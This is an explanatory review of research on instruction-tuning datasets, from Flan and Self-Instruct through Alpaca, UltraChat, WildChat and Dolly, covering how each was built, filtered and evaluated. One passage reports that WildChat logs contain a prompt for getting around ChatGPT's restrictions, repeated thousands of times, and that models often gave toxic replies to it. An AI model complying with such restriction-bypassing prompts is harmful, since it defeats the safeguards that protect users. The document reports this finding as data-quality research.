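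Few-shot templates put two, three or five solved examples into a training prompt. Earlier collections had mostly prepared a model for one format, either with examples or without. Mixing in few-shot templates improved MMLU scores in both formats, although the researchers had expected a trade-off. Making only 5% of the training prompts few-shot raised zero-shot performance markedly, and the best results came with shares anywhere between 10% and 90%. The exception in the table is zero-shot BBH, where scores were slightly higher without few-shot templates.

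Input inversion means reversing a task, such as giving the model a program and having it write the question that the program solves. The older collections often included inversions already, so the team added new ones only to the dialogue, programming and chain-of-thought data, at a rate of three for every ten ordinary examples. Without the new inversions, held-in scores barely changed, but zero-shot MMLU fell from 50.3 to 41.7.

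The effect is surprisingly large, because practice at writing the question for a piece of code does not obviously teach a model anything about a law or biology exam. Without the inversions, the whole collection scored lower than P3 alone on zero-shot MMLU, though it still scored higher than P3 on few-shot MMLU. The table has only one score per setting, so it is hard to tell how much of the drop another training run would reproduce. If the effect is real, it supports the idea that varying what a model must produce, as well as the subject matter, makes it more adaptable.

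Balancing means choosing a weight for each source instead of weighting sources equally or by size. The researchers used the leave-one-out results to narrow the options, then relied on judgment. Removing this step lowered zero-shot MMLU by about five points. But in the leave-one-out experiment, moving from equal to chosen weights raised the score by less than one point (47.3 to 48.1), so the benefit depends heavily on the rest of the recipe.

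Flan-T5 was also a better starting point for further training. When trained on a single task, it learned faster than plain T5 and reached higher scores. On some tasks with little training data, Flan-T5 did better with no further training than T5 did after training on the task. Flan-T5 had evidently gained something that carried over to new tasks, but we can't tell from such results whether it was an ability to use instructions.

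### Diversity against quantity

Diversity is hard to study in real collections because a new task changes the subject, wording, length and difficulty at once. Researchers also have not agreed on how to measure it. *Measuring Data Diversity for Instruction Tuning* (2025) notes that nobody has adequately checked whether existing measures predict how well a tuned model performs, and proposes a new measure.

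#### Rewriting strings

*Instruction Diversity Drives Generalization To Unseen Tasks* (Zhang, Wang and Charton, 2024) avoided these problems by using an artificial task. Each prompt contains a replacement rule and a string of letters, and the model must apply the rule to the first match in the string. For example, replacing "an" with "or" turns "banana" into "borana". The rule serves as the instruction and the string as the input, so the researchers could vary them independently.

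They trained small GPT-2 models from scratch on a fixed budget of a million examples. With $I$ rules and $S$ strings per rule,

$$I \times S = 10^6$$

so more rules meant fewer examples of each. A hundred rules would allow 10,000 examples per rule, while 100,000 rules would allow only ten. The team then tested every model on rules it had never seen. Models trained on fewer than 300 rules never generalised, however many examples they had of each. Models trained on 1,000 or more always did, even with only a handful of examples per rule. The change came abruptly, at around 400.

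A model trained on few rules can presumably lower its loss by memorising what each one does, while a model trained on thousands does better by reading the rule in the prompt. There are far too many possible output strings for lucky guesses to explain success. The experiment is therefore the clearest evidence that diversity can teach a model to use an instruction, although the instruction is very simple.

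Models also needed different kinds of rules to generalise. In one test, Zhang and colleagues trained models only on rules with a strict pattern: repeated letters, repeated groups of letters or mirrored groups. Models trained on one pattern scored zero on less regular rules, and combining repeated letters with repeated groups did not help. Models trained on all three patterns generalised when given enough rules.

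An uneven distribution of examples across rules mattered less. When a few rules supplied most of the examples, models trained on 1,000 rules did much worse, but those trained on 10,000 or more did hardly any worse. This is reassuring because real datasets always contain many more requests of some kinds than others.

In another variation, the rule did not apply to some strings, and the right answer was to copy them unchanged. Models trained on only a few rules copied every string. Llama-2, a pretrained model with 7 billion parameters, was tested on a harder task that required replacing a word and then encrypting the new one. When trained on few distinct instructions, it also solved only the cases where nothing had to change. Even a pretrained model therefore needed varied instructions to learn a task it could not already do.

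The exact thresholds do not carry over to ordinary language tasks. T0 improved with 39 datasets and one template for each, far fewer than 300 instructions, probably because its base model could already answer questions and summarise to some extent. The small GPT-2 models started with no knowledge from pretraining, a limitation the researchers acknowledge.

#### Tests on real data

*Only-IF* (Zhang, Wang and Charton, 2024), a follow-up by the same team, turned to ordinary datasets. The researchers first tuned DeepSeek-Coder, a base model for programming with 6.7 billion parameters. With 20,000 coding examples, it averaged 64.2% on four programming tests. Replacing 2,000 of these with general requests from Alpaca raised the average to 67.1%, slightly more than the 66.4% it reached with 75,000 coding examples. A little variety therefore helped more than a much larger quantity of similar data,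 but replacing 5,000 examples brought the average back down to 64.5%.

They then tuned Mistral-7B, a general base model, on UltraInteract, a dataset of mathematics, coding and logic problems. In some runs they replaced part of it with OpenOrca, which covers a wider range of requests. The benchmarks included IFEval, which checks whether answers meet precise requirements such as a word limit.

| Training data | Total examples | Average of all benchmarks | IFEval | Average without IFEval |
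|---|---|---|---|---|
| UltraInteract only | 20,000 | 39.1 | 25.3 | 47.3 |
| Half UltraInteract, half OpenOrca | 20,000 | 44.9 | 43.9 | 49.0 |
| UltraInteract only | 80,000 | 41.7 | 24.7 | 51.6 |
| 70,000 UltraInteract, 10,000 OpenOrca | 80,000 | 46.1 | 40.8 | 51.9 |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that diversity matters more than quantity, and the overall averages support them, with the varied set of 20,000 examples beating the narrow set of 80,000. But that lead comes from IFEval, which tests whether a model meets stated requirements. On the other benchmarks, the larger narrow set won by 2.6 points, and at 80,000 examples the added variety made almost no difference. Quadrupling the narrow data improved the model's knowledge and reasoning scores but not its ability to meet stated requirements, which needed a different kind of data. These separate results are better evidence about instruction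 following than the overall average.

More recent work on data selection also finds that variety helps, though only to a limited extent. *What Makes Good Instruction-Tuning Data?* (2026) selects training examples by how well they work as demonstrations in a prompt, with two extra steps to keep the selection diverse. Removing either step made the tuned models worse, but they still outperformed models trained on the full dataset. Past a certain point, adding examples helped little or hurt performance, because the additions were redundant or noisy.

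### Training with stripped and misleading instructions

The string experiments show that a model can learn to use instructions, but not that models tuned on real task collections do so. To investigate this, Kung and Peng (2023), in *Do Models Really Learn to Follow Instructions?*, damaged the instructions in Super-NaturalInstructions and trained models on the altered data. Most of their experiments used a Tk-Instruct model with 770 million parameters.

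In their first experiment, they stripped the definitions of classification tasks down to the permitted answers. The definition for a task where the model must pick the sentence that makes a short story implausible became just "Label: 1. Label: 2." For free-text tasks, they usually deleted the whole definition. They tested each model with the kind of definition it had trained on. With 10 to 800 training examples per task, the models with stripped definitions did almost as well as those with the originals, on both classification and free-text tasks.

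The second experiment kept the definitions but replaced the solved example in each training prompt with one that had a wrong answer in the right format. All the models received correct examples at test time. With up to 50 training instances per task, the models trained on misleading examples did about as well as the others. At 200, correct examples gave a slight advantage. In both experiments, the tuned models scored far higher than the untuned one. Kung and Peng report a rise from 22 to 46 ROUGE-L even with damaged instructions.

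#### The random-guess baseline

To find out where such gains came from, Kung and Peng looked at classification tasks alone. Untuned T5 gave one of the permitted answers only 27% of the time, and 12.8% of its answers were correct. After tuning on a single example per task, it gave a permitted answer 97% of the time and was correct 43% of the time, about the same as the 42.6% expected from picking a permitted answer at random.

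Of the untuned model's answers that were in the right format, about 47% were correct (12.8 out of 27), compared with about 44% for the tuned model (43 out of 97). The untuned model may have used the right format mainly on easier questions, so the two shares are not strictly comparable. Still, they give no sign that this minimal tuning improved the model's judgment, though it did teach the model to give answers that the scoring software could count.

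With 200 examples per task, the tuned model reached 52%, more than nine points above guessing. So guessing accounts for the first and largest part of the gain, but not all of it.

#### How far does the result go?

Kung and Peng conclude that the gains from instruction tuning may come from superficial patterns. Their evidence is strong for answer format but weaker for the broader claim that models ignore instructions, because they never removed information from the definition and the examples at the same time. Prompts with stripped definitions still had two correct solved examples, and prompts with misleading examples still had the full definition, so a model could have learned to use whichever part was intact.

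A smaller test on T0's data partly answers this objection, since T0's prompts have no solved examples. A 3-billion-parameter T0 trained and tested on stripped prompts scored 60.7, compared with 61.9 with the original prompts. But in T0's standard tests, the model chooses among given answers, and seeing two sentences followed by "yes", "maybe" and "no" may well be enough to suggest the task. The result supports the superficial reading for classification but has little bearing on tasks where the model must write its own answer.

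Larger models relied somewhat more on the definitions. After training on Super-NaturalInstructions, LLaMA, a 7-billion-parameter base model from Meta, did about three points worse with stripped definitions than with full ones. Alpaca, a version of LLaMA tuned on machine-written requests, is a better test because it had not trained on this collection. When Kung and Peng removed the definitions from its test prompts, its score on free-text tasks fell from 44.4 to 34.8, so it was evidently using the definitions for those tasks. Its classification score fell by only 3.4 points.

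Kung and Peng tested no model above 7 billion parameters. They also note that a base model may understand instructions to some degree before any tuning. If so, damaged training data might do little harm because it leaves that understanding in place.

### Does the wording matter?

Two earlier experiments seem to contradict Kung and Peng. Wei and colleagues trained two versions of FLAN without instructions. One received only inputs and outputs, such as an English sentence and its French translation. The other also received the task and dataset name before each input. Both did substantially worse than FLAN on four held-out task clusters.

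The comparison was unfair to the version trained on bare inputs, which had to be tested with an unfamiliar kind of prompt, instructions, because nothing else would have told it what to do. The version trained with dataset names does not have this problem, because Wei and colleagues tested it separately with instructions and with names. It did worse than FLAN either way, so natural wording must have given FLAN something useful that a dataset's name did not. Kung and Peng accept that removing instructions hurts performance, but argue that the model mainly loses information about the possible answers.

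#### Definitions and examples do not substitute for each other

Wang and colleagues trained 3-billion-parameter models on different parts of their instructions and tested each model on every combination. The table shows some of the ROUGE-L scores on held-out tasks. "Name only" means a short string made from the dataset's name and the task's category.

| Training prompts | Tested with definition only | Tested with two examples only | Tested with both |
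|---|---|---|---|
| Name only | 33.3 | 23.0 | 33.7 |
| Definition only | 45.0 | 36.4 | 46.4 |
| Two examples only | 22.4 | 49.3 | 52.3 |
| Definition and two examples | 42.1 | 49.0 | 54.3 |

A model trained on task definitions and tested with only a definition scored 45.0, while one trained and tested on task names alone scored 21.2. The tasks were unfamiliar and the prompts had no solved examples, so the definitions must have contributed a great deal. It is unclear how much of the difference comes from the description of the task and how much from the list of permitted answers, because nobody in these studies tested stripped definitions on Super-NaturalInstructions without examples.

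The columns on unfamiliar formats support a narrower view, that each model learned to use the particular kind of instruction in its training data. The model trained on examples fell to 22.4 when given only a definition, well below even the model trained on names. The model trained on definitions scored 36.4 with examples alone, 13 points less than the model trained on examples, and adding examples to a definition barely improved its score. A general ability to infer the task from a prompt should have carried over better.

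Training on both kinds largely solved the problem. That model scored within three points of the specialist on definitions and almost equalled the specialist on examples. Longpre and colleagues likewise found a benefit from mixing zero-shot and few-shot prompts. The result also helps explain why Kung and Peng saw so little damage from stripping the definitions. When a prompt has solved examples, the definition adds only about five points here (from 49.3 to 54.3), and even a stripped definition may preserve part of that gain.

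Other additions to the prompt did not raise the score. Adding two negative examples left it at 54.3, and adding explanations of the examples lowered it to 52.6, although contributors had put considerable effort into writing both.

#### T0 on another collection's prompts

T0 did poorly on Super-NaturalInstructions, scoring 32.3 against 30.2 for untuned T5. Kung and Peng found that much of this was because T0 didn't answer in the required form, rather than because it couldn't follow unfamiliar instructions. On classification tasks, T0 gave a permitted answer only 65% of the time and scored 34.0%, below random guessing.

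They then used constrained decoding, which lets the model generate only the permitted answers. T0's score rose to 51.3%, while a 770-million-parameter Tk-Instruct, trained on ten examples per task, reached 47.1% under the same conditions. T0 had therefore already been better at judging the answers. Its builders had scored it by rank classification, so their tests had never required it to write out an exact label.

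Constrained decoding could not help on tasks with free-text answers, where T0 scored 27.4 and the small Tk-Instruct scored 42.2. That gap may reflect the unfamiliar prompts, as Wang and colleagues suspected, or the different kinds of writing in the two collections. On classification, at least, T0's abilities carried over to the new prompts much better than the way it had learned to give its answers.

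## How did language models come to write instruction data?

Task collections contain only tasks that researchers had already annotated, a narrow sample of what people want from a language model. Hardly anyone had built a benchmark for turning down a job offer by email or planning a road trip, so templates could not produce such requests. *WizardLM* (2023) also criticizes these collections because all the examples from one source dataset share a few instructions, and because each instruction usually asks for a single thing, while real requests often combine several.

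For InstructGPT, OpenAI collected requests from its customers and paid people to write good answers. Honovich, Scialom and colleagues (2022) point out in *Unnatural Instructions* that this requires a live product with users and a large annotation budget. In December 2022, they and another team published a cheaper method, in which a language model writes both the requests and the answers, producing what researchers call synthetic data.

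### Self-Instruct

In *Self-Instruct*, Wang, Kordi and colleagues (2022) had GPT-3 write a dataset and then trained GPT-3 on it. When asked to explain the moon landing to a child, the base model had responded with more requests of the same kind. This tendency makes GPT-3 a poor assistant but a useful source of instructions.

The process starts with 175 seed tasks, which the researchers and their labmates wrote without consulting existing datasets. Each has an instruction and one solved example. To get new instructions, software draws eight from the pool, six written by people and two by GPT-3 in earlier rounds. It puts them in a numbered list under the line "Come up with a series of tasks" and ends the prompt with "Task 9:". GPT-3 continues the list, to Task 15 at most.

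GPT-3 then sorts the new instructions into classification tasks and others, guided by 31 sorted examples in the prompt. Next, it writes an output for each instruction and, where the task needs one, an input. For most tasks, it writes the input first. On classification tasks, this order produced too many inputs with the same label. When the task was to detect grammatical errors, for instance, GPT-3 usually wrote sentences that had none. The researchers therefore reversed the order for classification, so that GPT-3 first names the possible labels and then writes an input to fit each one.

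#### The ROUGE-L filter

A model that continues lists can easily repeat itself, so a new instruction enters the pool only if its ROUGE-L score against every instruction already there is below 0.7. Suppose the pool contains "Write a short poem about the sea" and GPT-3 proposes "Write a short poem about the moon". Both have seven words, and six of them match in the same order, so

$$R = P = \frac{6}{7}, \qquad \text{ROUGE-L} = \frac{6}{7} \approx 0.86$$

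and the filter rejects the second poem.

The filter compares words and ignores meaning. "Compose a brief verse on the ocean" describes much the same poem as the first instruction, but only "a" and "the" match, so it scores 0.29 and passes. "Translate the following sentence into Danish" would be rejected if the pool already contained the French version (0.83), although the two tasks need different knowledge.

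Further rules remove instructions that mention images or graphs, examples that give different outputs for the same input, and outputs that merely repeat the input. None of the rules checks whether an answer is correct. The process produced 52,445 instructions with 82,439 solved examples and cost about $600 in OpenAI fees. Outputs average 19 words, so the data still lean towards short answers.

#### The audit

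One of the researchers checked 200 random instructions, with one example of each. The instruction described a valid task in 92% of cases, the input suited it in 79%, and the output was acceptable in 58%. All three parts were sound in only 54%. GPT-3 answered "What is your salary?" with a fragment of Python code. For a task about finding the best-paid job candidate, it supplied rows of consecutive numbers and gave "Highest salary" as the answer. The 54% figure may be too high, because one example that passed explains how to tie shoelaces by telling the reader to wrap the lace around the shoe several times.

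Wang and colleagues argue that flawed examples are still useful because most have the right format or are partly correct, and their results support this. The table shows zero-shot scores on the 119 English test tasks of Super-NaturalInstructions, where each prompt contained only the task's definition. To compare with human-written data, the team trained GPT-3 on 50,000 examples from each of two task collections.

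| Model | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|
| GPT-3, untuned | 6.8 |
| GPT-3 trained on T0's data | 37.9 |
| GPT-3 trained on Self-Instruct data | 39.9 |
| InstructGPT (text-davinci-001) | 40.8 |
| GPT-3 trained on Super-NaturalInstructions | 49.5 |
| GPT-3 trained on Self-Instruct data, then Super-NaturalInstructions | 51.6 |

The 33-point rise from the first row to the third is weaker evidence of new abilities than it seems. Untuned GPT-3 scored badly partly because it produced irrelevant or repetitive text and did not stop. The same model scored 45.0 when Super-NaturalInstructions gave it a task definition and two solved examples. Apart from the seed tasks and the filter, the Self-Instruct data came from GPT-3 itself, so training on it could hardly have added new knowledge. The training probably taught GPT-3 to answer a request and then stop. On this benchmark, the gains levelled off after a few hundred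 instructions.

The researchers also wrote 252 requests that users might make, such as drafting emails and social media posts, and rated the answers without knowing which model had written them. On these requests, the gains from adding instructions continued up to about 16,000. The Self-Instruct model beat the versions of GPT-3 trained on the two task collections by a wide margin, and its share of acceptable answers was only five percentage points below InstructGPT's. The generated data therefore helped most with the kind of request that task collections lack.

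### Unnatural Instructions

Honovich and colleagues needed only 15 human-made examples, which they took from Super-NaturalInstructions and arranged in five sets of three. They prompted text-davinci-002, an instruction-tuned OpenAI model, with three examples at a time, and the model wrote a fourth. Each example contained an instruction, an input and any limits on the permitted answers.

The model writes the answer in a separate step. The software samples from the model's probabilities to get varied requests, then always takes the most probable next token to get accurate answers. Writing the request and answer together lowered the trained model's score by 1.7 ROUGE-L. The team then had a model reword each instruction, usually in two shorter and less formal ways, which expanded the dataset from 68,478 examples to 240,670.

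In a sample of 200 examples, 113 (56.5%) were entirely correct, close to the share in Self-Instruct. Nine had incomprehensible instructions, 35 had unsuitable inputs and 43 had wrong answers. The sample still covered 117 kinds of task, 85 of which appeared only once. At OpenAI's prices, each example cost about two cents before rewording, compared with a low estimate of 50 cents for a human-written one.

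#### Who needs to be the better writer?

Honovich and colleagues also tested whether the model that writes the data has to be instruction-tuned. They trained an 11-billion-parameter T5 on 2,000 examples from each of three combinations of data-writing models, then measured its performance on Super-NaturalInstructions tasks.

| Writer of the requests | Writer of the answers | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|
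| text-davinci-002 | text-davinci-002 | 48.7 |
| GPT-3 | text-davinci-002 | 44.2 |
| GPT-3 | GPT-3 | 4.1 |

GPT-3, a base model, could write usable requests, but its answers damaged the dataset. Many began correctly and then ran on into repetition or unrelated text because the model did not produce an end marker.

Self-Instruct had succeeded with answers from the same base model, probably because its prompts contained solved examples from other tasks and its software cut GPT-3 off as soon as it began a new task. The two results are consistent if GPT-3 could often answer correctly but needed help stopping. They also show how completely a tuned model can pick up a defect in the form of its training answers.

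### Better answers from a stronger teacher

Wang and colleagues tried to improve their data by keeping GPT-3's instructions and inputs but having text-davinci-003, a newer instruction-tuned model, rewrite all the outputs. GPT-3 trained on the new version did 10% better in human ratings. Researchers call training one model on the outputs of another, the teacher, distillation.

#### Alpaca

*Alpaca* (Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues, 2023) used text-davinci-003 to generate its whole dataset from the same 175 seed tasks, with a simpler process. According to the project's code page, *stanford alpaca*, the model wrote 20 instructions per call, with one solved example for each, and the team stopped treating classification tasks separately. A new prompt also stated requirements for the instructions, which a tuned model can follow, whereas a base model can only imitate a list.

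This produced 52,000 examples for less than $500. Training the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA on them to make Alpaca took three hours and cost less than $100. Five of the student researchers then compared Alpaca's answers with the teacher's on the Self-Instruct team's user-style requests, without knowing which model had written which. They preferred Alpaca's answers 90 times and the teacher's 89 times.

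That near tie shows that the answers looked alike to five readers, but not that Alpaca matched its teacher's knowledge. Taori and colleagues report that Alpaca's answers often contained made-up information, even compared with text-davinci-003's, and that one wrongly gave Dar es Salaam as the capital of Tanzania. Like text-davinci-003's answers, Alpaca's were also shorter than ChatGPT's. Training on a small dataset had given Alpaca its teacher's style, but much of its knowledge must have come from LLaMA's pretraining.

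#### GPT4-Alpaca

The next experiment isolates the effect of the answers. In *Instruction Tuning with GPT-4*, Peng, Li and colleagues (2023) kept Alpaca's 52,000 prompts, collected one GPT-4 answer to each, and trained the same LLaMA model on the same schedule. They also had ChatGPT translate the prompts into Chinese so that GPT-4 could answer them in that language.

GPT-4's answers were generally longer. Crowdworkers found the model trained on them more helpful than Alpaca in 54% of comparisons and less helpful in 20%. On honesty and harmlessness, they most often rated the two models as tied, and they preferred Alpaca slightly more often than the new model.

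An automatic test ranked the models differently. On 9,000 examples from Unnatural Instructions, Alpaca had a higher average ROUGE-L score than both GPT-4 and the model trained on GPT-4's answers. Peng and colleagues suggest that the two lower-scoring models often gave the right short answer but surrounded it with conversational wording. Every extra word lowers the ROUGE-L score, so a measure that suited task collections became misleading once models gave conversational answers.

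### Evol-Instruct: harder prompts

*WizardLM* describes Evol-Instruct, a method for making prompts harder rather than improving the answers. Its inventors thought that most human-written prompts were easy, because few annotators are experts and difficult prompts are tiring to write.

They began with Alpaca's 52,000 prompts and had ChatGPT rewrite them over four rounds. For each prompt, software chose one of six operations at random:

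- add a constraint
- deepen the question
- replace general ideas with specific ones
- require more steps of reasoning
- add a complicated input, such as a table or code
- write a new and rarer request in the same field

The first five operations aim to make a prompt only "a bit harder". The instruction for adding a constraint, for example, allows 10 to 20 extra words. The inventors feared that a dataset full of extremely hard prompts would make the trained model worse at everything else. In an invented example, adding a constraint might turn "Write a short poem about the sea" into "Write a short poem about the sea that never uses the words water, wave or blue and ends with a question". This adds 14 words, and the new prompt's ROUGE-L score against the original is 0.5, low enough to pass even Self-Instruct's filter for new instructions.

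ChatGPT also answered each rewritten prompt. The software then discarded a rewrite in any of four cases:

- ChatGPT judged that it added nothing to the original.
- The answer contained "sorry" and had fewer than 80 words.
- The answer consisted only of punctuation and very common words.
- The rewrite had copied phrases from the rewriting instructions.

A prompt whose rewrite failed went back into the pool for another attempt. The final set had 250,000 examples. Four rounds with no failures would have produced 260,000, including the originals, so the rules apparently rejected about one rewrite in twenty.

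As in Self-Instruct, no rule tests whether the answer is right. This matters more here because the method deliberately moves towards questions that are difficult for ChatGPT. The rules reject a short apology but accept a long, confident mistake. Human judges nevertheless preferred a model trained on 70,000 of these examples to one trained on as many real conversations. Its lead was 12.4 points on a test set that the method's inventors built to include more hard requests, but only 3.8 points on an existing one. *Orca* (2023) still counts this dataset and Alpaca's among those with too little variety and complexity.

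### Conversations that users shared

All the datasets above consist of single exchanges, but people who use a chatbot ask follow-up questions, correct it and change their minds. ShareGPT, a website where people could post their conversations with ChatGPT, provided examples of this. LMSYS, a group of researchers at several universities, trained its chatbot *Vicuna* (2023) on about 70,000 of these conversations.

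The team converted the web pages to plain formatted text, filtered out some inappropriate or poor conversations, and split long ones into pieces that fit the model's context. They raised the maximum length from Alpaca's 512 tokens to 2,048 and computed the loss only on ChatGPT's turns. LMSYS released the model's weights but did not plan to release the conversations.

Xu, Guo and colleagues (2023) note in *Baize* that people tend to share conversations when they are happy with the answers, so users have already done some quality control on this source. The same habit biases the sample, since failed and abandoned conversations rarely reach the site. Posts may also contain sensitive personal information, and it is often unclear who owns the text.

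### Conversations with a simulated user

#### Baize

Xu and colleagues wanted conversations without those problems, so they had ChatGPT write both sides. Each conversation started from a real question from Quora or Stack Overflow, a site for programmers. ChatGPT received the question with a description of the format and wrote the entire transcript in a single response. This produced 111,500 conversations for about $100.

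The one-call method was cheap because the software did not have to resend the growing conversation for every new turn, but it made the replies shorter than ChatGPT's usual ones. For a later version, the team kept the simulated user's turns but had ChatGPT write each reply separately. On average, replies became about four times as long for Quora-based questions and about twice as long for Stack Overflow ones. A model trained on the first version would have learned to reply more briefly than ChatGPT normally did.

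Another limitation is that simulated users can be more orderly than real ones. In a sample conversation about a faulty Google Play account, the simulated user asks how to carry out one of the suggestions, then whether it will delete anything, then what to do if it fails. Each question follows neatly from the last answer. A real user might have misread the instructions, left out the type of phone or lost patience.

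#### UltraChat

*Enhancing Chat Language Models by Scaling High-quality Instructional Conversations* (Ding, Chen and colleagues, 2023) introduced UltraChat, a dataset of almost 1.5 million conversations generated without human questions. One copy of ChatGPT played the user and another played the assistant. The researchers reasoned that the opening line sets a conversation's topic, so they put most of their effort into varying the openings.

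The team collected three kinds of prompts. For questions about the world, ChatGPT listed 30 topics, then 30 to 50 subtopics for each, then ten questions per subtopic, and then ten more based on each of those questions. The team added questions about the 10,000 people, places and things that appear most often in Wikipedia. For writing requests, ChatGPT wrote instructions for 20 types of text and then made about 80% of them more detailed. For work on existing text, the team took passages from a large web corpus, and ChatGPT wrote five instructions for each.

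When the copy of ChatGPT playing the user saw only the conversation so far, it tended to slip into the role of the assistant, as might be expected of a model trained to write helpful replies. Ding and colleagues call this failure "role exchange". To counter it, they used prompts that gave the user various personalities and, for writing requests, restated the purpose of the conversation. They also deleted the simulated users' thank-yous, which were too frequent to be realistic.

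UltraChat had a wider vocabulary than the seven other datasets in the team's comparison and came second in variety of topics. Neither measure compares the text with what real users write, so UltraChat could score well on both and still miss common kinds of request.

### WildChat: logs with consent

For *WildChat*, Zhao, Ren and colleagues (2024) collected real conversations by offering free online access to two chatbots, one running GPT-3.5 and the other GPT-4. Users didn't need an account, but before chatting they had to agree to the collection and release of their conversations, then confirm that agreement.

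The first full release covers the service's use from April 2023 to the end of April 2024. The service recorded individual exchanges, which the team joined into conversations by matching earlier text, IP addresses and browser details. They used software to remove names, phone numbers and other personal details, and replaced IP addresses with codes. After setting aside 14,743 conversations for a benchmark, they released 1,039,785 conversations from about 205,000 IP addresses.

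The requests are not much like the tasks in a task collection. In a sample of English conversations, 62% of opening requests asked for creative writing or similar assistance, while 14% asked for analysis or an explanation of a decision. Coding, factual questions and mathematical reasoning each made up 6 to 7%. Only 53% of all exchanges were in English.

Logs of real conversations also have defects. At least one of two automatic classifiers flagged 10% of user messages as toxic, mostly for sexual content, possibly in part because the service was free and required no account. One prompt for getting around ChatGPT's restrictions appears 3,903 times, from 211 users, and at least one classifier flagged 62% of the replies to it as toxic. Training on the raw logs therefore also trains a model to comply with such prompts.

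A later release, WildChat-4.8M, runs to July 2025. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026) reports huge spikes in daily conversations late in that period and attributes much of this traffic to something other than conversation, so it analyzes only data from before September 2024. Logs from a public chatbot can evidently contain many requests that no person typed.

What a chat log contains also depends on where it was collected, so neither WildChat nor LMSYS-Chat-1M is a neutral sample of what people ask. *Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity* (2026) describes LMSYS-Chat-1M as a million conversations that users had with 25 models through the Vicuna demonstration and Chatbot Arena, a site for comparing chatbots. *WildVis* (2024) maps the topics in both datasets and finds a cluster of requests for image-generator prompts in WildChat and a cluster of chemistry questions in LMSYS-Chat-1M.

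### Synthetic prompts and real prompts

People often call all of these datasets synthetic, but they differ in which parts a model wrote.

| Dataset | Opening request | Later user turns | Replies | Conversations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca | text-davinci-003 | None | text-davinci-003 | 52,000 |
| UltraChat | ChatGPT | ChatGPT | ChatGPT | 1.47 million |
| Baize | ChatGPT, from a real question | ChatGPT | ChatGPT | 111,500 |
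| Vicuna's ShareGPT data | Users | Users | ChatGPT | 70,000 |
| WildChat | Users | Users | GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 | 1.04 million |

Model-written requests tend to be short and tidy. Zhao and colleagues counted an average of 20 tokens per user message in Alpaca, 94 in ShareGPT and 296 in WildChat, where people often paste in long texts. OpenAI's classifier flagged 6% of user messages in WildChat as toxic and almost none in Alpaca. A model trained only on prompts like Alpaca's therefore gets little training in handling long or toxic messages.

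Zhao and colleagues also tested how well each dataset covers the others. They trained a separate copy of Llama-2 on the opening requests from each dataset, then measured how much probability each copy assigned to requests from the other datasets. The copy trained on WildChat predicted Open Assistant and ShareGPT requests better than any other copy that had not trained on them, and came close to the best on Alpaca and Dolly. WildChat's size may partly explain this, because the team did not train every copy on the same number of requests.

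In ShareGPT and WildChat, real users wrote the prompts, but models wrote the answers, as in Alpaca. The usual masked loss counts only the answer tokens, so every token the student is trained to predict came from a model. The users' prompts determine which situations the student is trained on, but it learns how to respond from the teacher's answers.

In *Self-Alignment with Instruction Backtranslation*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2023) reversed this arrangement. They started with web documents that people had written and trained a model to write a request that each document could answer. The same model then selected the best pairs for further training. Because the synthetic prompts are paired with human completions, the student learns to write as people do on the web, including people who were not answering a question.

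## What did people write when asked for instruction data directly?

In April 2023, two projects released datasets in which people wrote both the requests and the replies. Employees of Databricks, a company that sells software for building AI systems, wrote Dolly. Volunteers wrote OpenAssistant Conversations through a website run with the non-profit group LAION.

Databricks had a legal reason to ask people for data. It had trained an earlier model, Dolly 1.0, on Alpaca's data, and people kept asking whether they could use the model commercially. Databricks answered "probably not" in *Free Dolly* (2023), because OpenAI's terms are meant to prevent anyone from using its models' output to build a competitor. OpenAssistant, a volunteer project, was more concerned with quality. In *OpenAssistant Conversations*, Kilcher, von Rütte and colleagues (2023) argue that synthetic datasets lack complexity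 and creativity because they depend on a fixed list of instruction types. LAION's *Supervised Datasets*, part of the project's documentation, adds that P3 and Natural Instructions do not look like normal conversation.

### Dolly: a contest for employees

Databricks had 5,000 employees and knew that OpenAI had trained InstructGPT on about 13,000 demonstrations from 40 labellers. It took seven kinds of task from the InstructGPT paper and added a free-form category. The examples below come from Qiita's *Free Dolly* (2023), a Japanese translation of the company's announcement.

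| Category | Example |
|---|---|
| Open question answering | Why do people like comedy films? |
| Closed question answering | A question about protons and neutrons, with a Wikipedia paragraph that answers it |
| Information extraction | Listing the names and measurements in a Wikipedia passage |
| Summarisation | Condensing a Wikipedia passage |
| Brainstorming | Fun things to do with friends this weekend |
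| Classification | Sorting items into animals, minerals and vegetables |
| Creative writing | A poem or a love letter |
| Free-form | Anything else |

Databricks told employees not to take anything from the web except Wikipedia, which they could use only for some categories. It also told them not to use generative AI to write either the instruction or the response. At first, each employee wrote both, which presumably led them to ask things they already knew. Halfway through, the company let them answer colleagues' questions instead, if they reworded the question and could reasonably expect to answer it correctly.

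Databricks employees had other work to do, so the company turned the job into a contest, with a nightly leaderboard and a prize for the top 20 contributors. Engineer Mike Conover recalled in a Latent Space podcast interview, *Mapping the future of truly Open Models and Training Dolly for $30*, that chief executive Ali Ghodsi also emailed thousands of staff twice a day. The company had doubted that it would get even 10,000 records, but reported more than 15,000 within a week.

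These records were far more expensive than synthetic ones. In *Databricks releases free data for training AI models for commercial use*, Nellis and Hu report Ghodsi's estimate that the effort cost millions of dollars. Even at two million, each record would have cost more than 130 dollars, compared with about one cent for Alpaca.

#### Quality checks

Nellis and Hu also report that Databricks vetted the data, but don't say how. The company kept its guidelines short so that more people would finish the task, and acknowledged that writers might therefore follow them less closely. In its description of the dataset, it warns users "Caveat emptor" (buyer beware). After the release, Databricks removed records whose response was identical to the instruction, and reference passages that were identical to the response. A simple comparison of two text fields would have caught both errors, so the original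 vetting can't have been very thorough.

Databricks nevertheless presented Dolly as better than synthetic data, which it said often contains made-up facts, because professionals had written it. These professionals worked at a software company, and Ghodsi conceded in Tech Brew's *Why Databricks tapped its entire workforce to write training data* (2023) that most of the employees were men, with "very few doctors, very few musicians". The announcement illustrates the model's quality with sample outputs, one of which is wrong. Asked to explain the default settings of a Databricks product from a passage in its prompt, the model wrote that people who use the programming interface must explicitly request the "pro" version. According to the passage, they must request the "serverless" version. One mistake by the tuned model is weak evidence about the training records, but it does not support the claim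 of high quality either.

#### What the employees wrote

Conover had noticed that a model tuned on short completions gives short answers, so he valued full explanations. In one record, the answer to a question about building a campfire was four paragraphs long. Summaries were the hardest to collect because they are long and require thought. Listing the names in a passage was easier, and he could imagine doing it while watching television.

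He also thought ChatGPT had given people firm expectations of a chatbot, and that many employees wrote the kind of answer they would want from one. ChatGPT could therefore influence their style even though they were banned from using AI tools.

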